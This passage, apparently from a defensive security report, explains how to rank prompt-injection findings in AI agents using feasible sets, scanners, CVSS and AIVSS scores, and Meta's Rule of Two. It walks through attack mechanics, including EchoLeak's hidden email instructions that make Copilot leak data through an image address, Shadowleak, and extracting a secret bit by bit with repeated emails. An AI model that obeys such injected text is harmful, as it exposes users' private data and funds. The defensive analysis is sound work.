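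Repetition makes the leak worse. A six-digit code has a million possible values, just under 2²⁰, so it fits in 20 binary digits. If such an agent passed the same code to its quarantined model with every email, an attacker could recover it with 20 emails, each asking about a different binary digit. The simplest remedy is to keep secrets out of any query that also contains a stranger's text.

### Allow-lists and trusted records

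A type often allows many more values than the task requires. The user has 50 contacts, but perhaps only four of them are parties to the contract. If the code looks up the parties in the company's records and rejects everyone else, the bound for flow B falls from 5.6 bits to 2. If there is only one other party, the email cannot influence who receives the contract.

The same can work for the payment if the code requires each invoice to match an order and a delivery that employees recorded. For an invented invoice, the feasible set would then exclude "paid", even if the quarantined model labeled the invoice genuine.

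*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues for this kind of check because an agent that is allowed to use a payment tool may still call it with an account number that an attacker chose. Microsoft gives a working example for Teams messages. When an agent with untrusted context tries to post in a channel, the policy fetches the channel's member list from the server and compares it with the list of people who may read the content. If any member is not on the second list, the application asks the user.

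Some experimental evidence supports putting the limit in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several defences of a secret against an attacker that learned from each response. All the defences that relied on the model failed. The only one that never failed was a program that searched each response for the secret before delivery. This approach suits cases where the developer can state exactly what must not leave the system. For a recipient or an account number, the developer usually needs a list of permitted values instead.

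Small differences in what the code checks can change the feasible set completely, as three of Dongol's examples show:

- A limit of one outgoing message per task restricts how many messages leave, but not which. An injected message that goes first can send a reset code, and the application then refuses the legitimate reply.
- If the user's approval covers the next message whatever it contains, an injected message can use it. If it covers the exact text, the agent can send only that text.
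- An allow-list with a single web address leaves no choice of address, but the attacker may still choose whether the agent fetches it. An instruction to fetch the permitted page if a secret is 0, and a forbidden page otherwise, reveals whether the secret is 0 to someone who can see when the agent acts.

The last case is Metere's extra outcome again. One permitted value plus a refusal makes two outcomes, or one bit.

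A check against a record also depends on who can change the record. Barracuda's invoice email was an attempt to change a vendor's payment details. If an assistant can update the supplier file on the strength of an email, the next payment takes the attacker's account number from a trusted source. The limit on payments therefore fails if updates to the file are not limited as well. Allow-lists also reject new suppliers and first-time contacts until somebody adds them. Dongol's test would not reveal that drawback, because an agent that may not call any tool passes it easily, so developers have to measure separately how much useful work the agent can still do.

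## How would a security team rank prompt-injection findings?

Limits in an agent's code help only where developers have set them, and a company with many agents will usually need a scanner to find where limits are missing. The scanner lists flows, and someone has to decide which to fix first.

### What scanners find

Some scanners trace a user's input only as far as the model's prompt. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt*, for example, warns when user input can reach the prompt, which happens by design in every chatbot. More useful scanners follow the model's output to a sink, such as a database query or an operating-system command.

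*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) tests a scanner of this kind, AgentFuzz, on 20 popular open-source agents. AgentFuzz first finds the sinks in an agent's code. A language model then writes prompts meant to make the agent use the tool containing a particular sink, and AgentFuzz keeps rewriting the prompts that come closest. When a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks whether the command arrives intact.

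The 20 agents had 828 sinks, and AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable, although for 14 of them they first had to get around the model's instructions or safety training. An older scanner, LLMSmith, looks for a chain of function calls from the user's input to a sink. On the same agents, it found 10 real vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

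Liu and colleagues also inspected 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had not reported. In 78 of them, users had no control over what reached the sink. In four, users had some control, but the code accepted only safe values, such as certain numbers. The last was a real vulnerability, which AgentFuzz missed because the agent stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only after a second message. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities in total, though a single case is weak evidence for that estimate.

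In these tests, the attacker types the prompt. An attacker who can only send the agent an email faces the same sinks and checks in the code, but may find it harder to get the model to follow their instructions.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned far more software by analysing code without running it. The scanner treated the model's output as the untrusted source and found 263 candidate vulnerabilities in 4,772 public code repositories. A language model then discarded those where outsiders had no influence on the prompt or where the code already contained an effective check. Of the remaining 114, 78 were real and 36 were false alarms.

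The paper lists 101 paths from a model to a sink, in 75 projects. Seventy-four end in code or command execution, 15 in file operations, 9 in network requests, 2 in emails and 1 in a database query. The researchers submitted 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 by publication.

He and colleagues held back other findings, some because they were in demonstration code and some because they gave access only to local files that were not sensitive. This is a form of triage. The judgement about local files depends on which files an attacker could reach, so they were informally using the feasible set.

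### EchoLeak and its two CVSS scores

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what the usual severity scores contain. Researchers at Aim Security, who named it, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the vulnerability became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

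*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider sends an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's application loads the image automatically, which sends those details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

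Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. The record in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, contains both assessments. They agree that the attack is easy and that the loss of confidentiality is high. Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity and a "changed scope", meaning that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. CVSS adds a score for how easy the attack is to a score for its impact, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changes:

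NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

None of these ratings describes which data the attacker can obtain or where that data can be sent. Another Copilot flaw, in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), has the same ratings that Microsoft gave EchoLeak, and so the same score of 9.3. A third, in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), has the ratings that the NVD gave EchoLeak and scores 7.5. Lacombe and Bardin criticise CVSS for tending to assume the worst case, regardless of what an attacker can do with a bug.

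Another score, EPSS, does separate the three. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. EchoLeak's is about 7.2%, compared with 0.5% and 0.7% for the other two. But the EchoLeak estimate dates from November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed the flaw, so it is hard to read as a forecast about Copilot.

To find EchoLeak's feasible set, an analyst would have to determine which data could end up in the image address and which servers could receive it. The data could come from any email or file that Copilot could retrieve for the employee. It could reach the attacker's server even though the application loaded images only from approved domains, because one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from other addresses. An analyst who checked only the list of approved domains would have ranked the flaw much too low.

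The feasible set also helps a team compare fixes. If the application stopped loading outside images, Copilot's answer would still carry the untrusted label, but the worst outcome would fall from stolen documents to a misleading answer. Replacing the image with a link that the employee has to click would still let an attacker send the same data to the same destinations, and would only make the theft less likely.

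EchoLeak also shows that ranking by sink can mislead. FIDES by default treats an answer to the user as inconsequential, but in EchoLeak the data leaked through the answer. The summary in the office assistant example carries little risk of such a leak only because the user's screen displays it as plain text.

### AIVSS and the Rule of Two

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Huang (2026) introduced the current draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a CVSS score with a score for the agent's own risks, a threat multiplier and a factor for any mitigations. The agent's score is based on ten factors that can amplify the effect of a flaw.

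Unlike CVSS, AIVSS accounts for the same flaw being more dangerous in a more powerful agent. This is more useful for comparing agents than for comparing flows within one agent. The reminder and the payment belong to the same office assistant, so factors that describe the assistant would amplify both equally. Any difference between their scores would have to come from other parts of the score.

OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal scales. A team may score a factor's low, medium and high levels as 1, 2 and 3, but the step from low to medium may not be as serious as the step from medium to high. Adding ten such scores is valid only if the steps are equal, so an agent with a total of 20 is not necessarily twice as risky as one with 10.

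A much simpler approach is to check for a dangerous combination of abilities. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, explains that an agent with all three is susceptible to data theft through indirect prompt injection. Meta extended the idea in its Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

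- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

The rule would have flagged both EchoLeak and Shadowleak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how, in Shadowleak, a hidden instruction in an email could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker's web address. A team can apply the rule using a list of each agent's tools, without reading any code, and rank the agents with all three properties first.

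The rule rates an agent as a whole, so findings within the same agent tie. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks any two properties as "Safe" and all three as "Danger". The office assistant has all three, so its reminder and its payment are both rated "Danger". "Safe" is also an exaggeration. An assistant that reads emails and private records but only writes summaries has two properties, yet an attacker could still use it to trick an employee into paying a criminal, with an email like the one Barracuda found. Meta is more careful and promises only that the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences.

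### Ranking the email agent's four flows

To compare the methods, suppose that the sender of an email can bring about every outcome that the office assistant's code allows. The team estimates the losses as follows. The figures are only illustrations:

- **Reminder:** A false or missing reminder costs at most 50 euros in wasted time.
- **Contract:** Four of the 50 contacts are parties to the contract, so sending it to them costs nothing. Sending it to any of 45 others costs 500 euros in legal work. The last contact works for a competitor, and sending it there costs 40,000 euros.
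- **Summary:** A false summary could persuade the user to pay a criminal. The user can approve payments of up to 5,000 euros alone.
- **Payment:** Paying a fraudulent invoice costs 10,000 euros.

| Flow | Label | Feasible values | Weighted control | Worst feasible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reminder | Untrusted | 2 | 1 | 50 euros |
| B: contract | Untrusted | 50 | 1 | 40,000 euros |
| C: summary | Untrusted | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 | 5,000 euros |
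| D: payment | Untrusted | 2 | 1 | 10,000 euros |

The taint label gives all four flows the same rank. Ranking by the number of feasible values puts the summary first and the contract second, with the reminder and the payment tied for last. Ranking by the worst feasible loss puts the contract first, followed by the payment, the summary and the reminder. Only this last ranking is one that a manager would recognise as a list of priorities.

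Weighted control solved the problem of harmless values in ordinary software, but here it ties all four flows again. Using the estimated losses as weights, the calculations for the reminder and the payment are:

reminder: (50 + 0) / (50 + 0) = 1

payment: (10,000 + 0) / (10,000 + 0) = 1

When an attacker fully controls a yes-or-no choice, they can reach every possible value, so the weights cancel out, whatever their size. This is why the contract and the summary both score 1.

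Dividing did no harm when Lacombe and Bardin compared overflow sizes, because all the sizes had the same range and weight function, so every score had the same denominator. A calendar and a payment system have no common range. If the team leaves out the division, the reminder scores 50 euros and the payment 10,000 euros, so the team can compare them.

A hospital might measure harm to patients instead of money, as long as it applies the same scale to every tool. The estimates can also be rough. The contract stays above the payment as long as a leak to the competitor costs more than 10,000 euros. A team that can't say whether the leak would cost 5,000 or 50,000 euros should treat the two flows as equally urgent, but it can still put both above the reminder.

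### The worst value or the sum

Writing L(e) for the loss from an outcome e, the ranking above uses:

worst feasible loss = maximum of L(e) over all e in F(v)

Weighted control without the division would instead use a sum:

summed loss = sum of L(e) over all e in F(v)

For the contract, the sum is 45 × 500 + 40,000 = 62,500 euros. But if each email can make the assistant send the contract only once, no single email can cause that loss. An attacker who can choose the recipient and wants to do the most damage will choose the competitor, so the maximum is the better measure.

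Summing the loss over all possible outputs is useless for ranking free text. Suppose only one in a billion of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible summaries would trick the user into paying 5,000 euros. That would be 10⁹⁹¹ summaries, most of them slightly different wordings of the same lies, with a summed loss of 5 × 10⁹⁹⁴ euros. The summary would rank first on any list, even if the most the user could lose were one cent.

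Lacombe and Bardin had a good reason to add up weights. With a memory bug, an analyst often doesn't know which overflow size will reach something useful, so a bug that allows many small sizes gives an attacker more chances. Taking only the highest weight would give the same score to every bug that can overflow by a single byte, even if some can also overflow by thousands. The office assistant's team has better information because it knows which contact works for the competitor.

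Repeated attacks are a second reason to add losses together. An attacker who sends two emails could get the assistant to send the contract first to the competitor and then to someone else, for a loss of 40,500 euros. With enough emails, the loss would reach the full 62,500 euros. A team that expects repeated attacks can add up the worst outcomes an attacker could achieve with a realistic number of emails, or limit in code how often the assistant can send the contract.

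An attacker's ability to choose the outcome can matter more than the number of possible outcomes. If an email could make the assistant send the contract but the assistant picked the contact at random, the average loss would be 62,500 / 50 = 1,250 euros. If the attacker could choose the contact, the loss would rise to 40,000 euros, even though the sink, the label and the 50 possible recipients are the same.

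Attackers do not always want the outcome that costs the victim most. The payment in flow D goes to a payee already on file, so a stranger gains nothing from triggering it, while a dishonest supplier gains 10,000 euros. The worst feasible loss is therefore an upper limit on the damage, and a security team would estimate separately how likely anyone is to cause it.

### A procedure for triage

A team can combine these methods in an order that leaves the most laborious work for the fewest findings:

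1. Use taint tracking to discard sinks that untrusted data cannot influence. This has to include data that the agent stores and uses later.
2. For each remaining sink, read the code between the model and the sink and work out which values it allows. Assume that the model can output anything.
3. Estimate the loss from the worst of those values, in the same unit for every tool.
4. Starting with the largest losses, test how easily an attacker can bring them about.

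Applied to the 83 sinks that Liu and colleagues inspected, the first two steps would leave only the one real vulnerability. Accurate taint tracking would remove the 78 sinks that users could not control, and reading the code would remove the 4 with effective checks. The reduction therefore depends mostly on accurate tracking. LLMSmith's 332 false alarms came mainly from wrongly reconstructed function calls, sinks that users could not control, and checks that the scanner did not recognise.

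The second step requires care, because a check may allow more than its developer intended. He et al. found an example in gpt-engineer, a tool that lets a model edit code. It was meant to change files only in one folder, but it checked the start of each file path without working out where the path finally led. The model could therefore write to any file that the program had permission to change, so the feasible set included files outside the project. The list of approved domains in EchoLeak failed in much the same way.

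A team can sometimes rank two flows without estimating harm. If both lead to the same sink and one feasible set contains the other, the flow with the larger set is at least as dangerous. In the earlier example of two payments, an attacker who can fill in any account number and amount can also pay the invoice on file. KOOBE, a tool that selects memory bugs for building exploits, uses a similar rule. Lacombe and Bardin point out that KOOBE's rule could not have compared any two of the bugs in their ratings experiment, so a team should expect to rank only some pairs this way.

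For the fourth step, a team can partly automate the search for attacks. *VeriGrey* (2026) tests for indirect prompt injection by adapting fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for inputs that reach new branches of a program. The paper argues that new branches are a poor guide for testing agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on which tool the model calls.

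The tests should include text that persuades as well as text that gives orders. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgment manipulation. In one of their examples, a scientific paper contains the claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent reviewing it becomes too favourable. The text contains no instruction, and the agent makes no unauthorised tool call. For this reason, Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting against injected instructions but not against this kind of influence. They propose the following condition:

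J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here, J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request and d is the document. The symbol δ stands for any text that should not affect the correct answer, and ⊕ means adding it to the document. A team can test this by adding such text to an invoice, for instance praise for the supplier, and checking whether the assistant's decision changes.

The results need careful handling. Suppose that an email designed to send the contract to the competitor works 2% of the time, and one designed to trigger the payment works 30% of the time. If attempts are independent and each loss can occur only once, the expected losses are:

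| Emails sent | Contract | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 euros | 3,000 euros |
| 15 | about 10,500 euros | about 9,950 euros |
| 100 | about 34,700 euros | about 10,000 euros |

The payment ranks first if the attacker sends one email, but the contract ranks first if they send 15. An attacker can easily send 15 emails, so a low success rate is a weak reason to rank a large loss lower. Success rates are more useful for ranking findings with similar losses.

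### When source, sink and permission are enough

Many teams could reasonably skip the second step, because a tool's permissions already limit the loss. If the assistant's payment account can transfer at most 100 euros a day, no email can make it lose more than that in a day, whatever the code allows. A team can also usually read the source, the sink and the permission from an agent's configuration, which is much quicker than tracing what happens to each argument.

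For the most serious sinks, the feasible set may add little. About three quarters of the paths He and colleagues found end in code or command execution. An attacker who can write the whole command can do anything the program's account can do, so that account's permissions determine the worst outcome. The feasible set is useful only if a check in the code restricts the command.

Ranking by permissions gives the wrong order when the code allows much less than the tool does. Suppose the assistant's account can transfer up to 50,000 euros. Both payments in the earlier pair would then be ranked as having a worst loss of 50,000 euros, even though the code limits the loss from one of them to the 10,000 euros on the invoice. Among the four flows, ranking by permissions would raise flow D's worst loss from 10,000 to 50,000 euros and put it above the contract.

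A permission allows at least as much as the code that uses it, so an estimate of the worst loss based on permissions may be too high but not too low, provided the team has recognised every sink. EchoLeak shows how a team could miss one, since an answer on a screen does not look like an outgoing message. Findings can still be ranked too low as well as too high, because overrating one flow pushes others down, as happened to the contract. A sensible compromise is to rank all findings by source, sink and permission first, then work out feasible sets only for those near the top. Teams with few agents and tight permissions may never need the second step.

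Testing needs few computing resources. AgentFuzz used about three and a half hours of processor time per agent and at most 6.90 dollars in model fees. Estimating harm takes more effort because it requires people who know the business. A security team can't tell from the assistant's code that one of the 50 contacts works for a competitor, and the estimate may be out of date as soon as someone adds a contact or a tool.

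There is little evidence from agents on how much the extra work improves a ranking. Liu et al. and He et al. measured whether their scanners' findings were real, but did not compare ways of ordering them. Wang et al. catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for tracing what agents do, and found that none evaluates the complete chain of records in an agent's run. A direct comparison would need a few dozen confirmed findings from real agents. Independent experts would rank them without seeing any scores, and researchers could then check whether ranking by feasible loss matches the experts' ranking more closely than ranking by source, sink and permission does.
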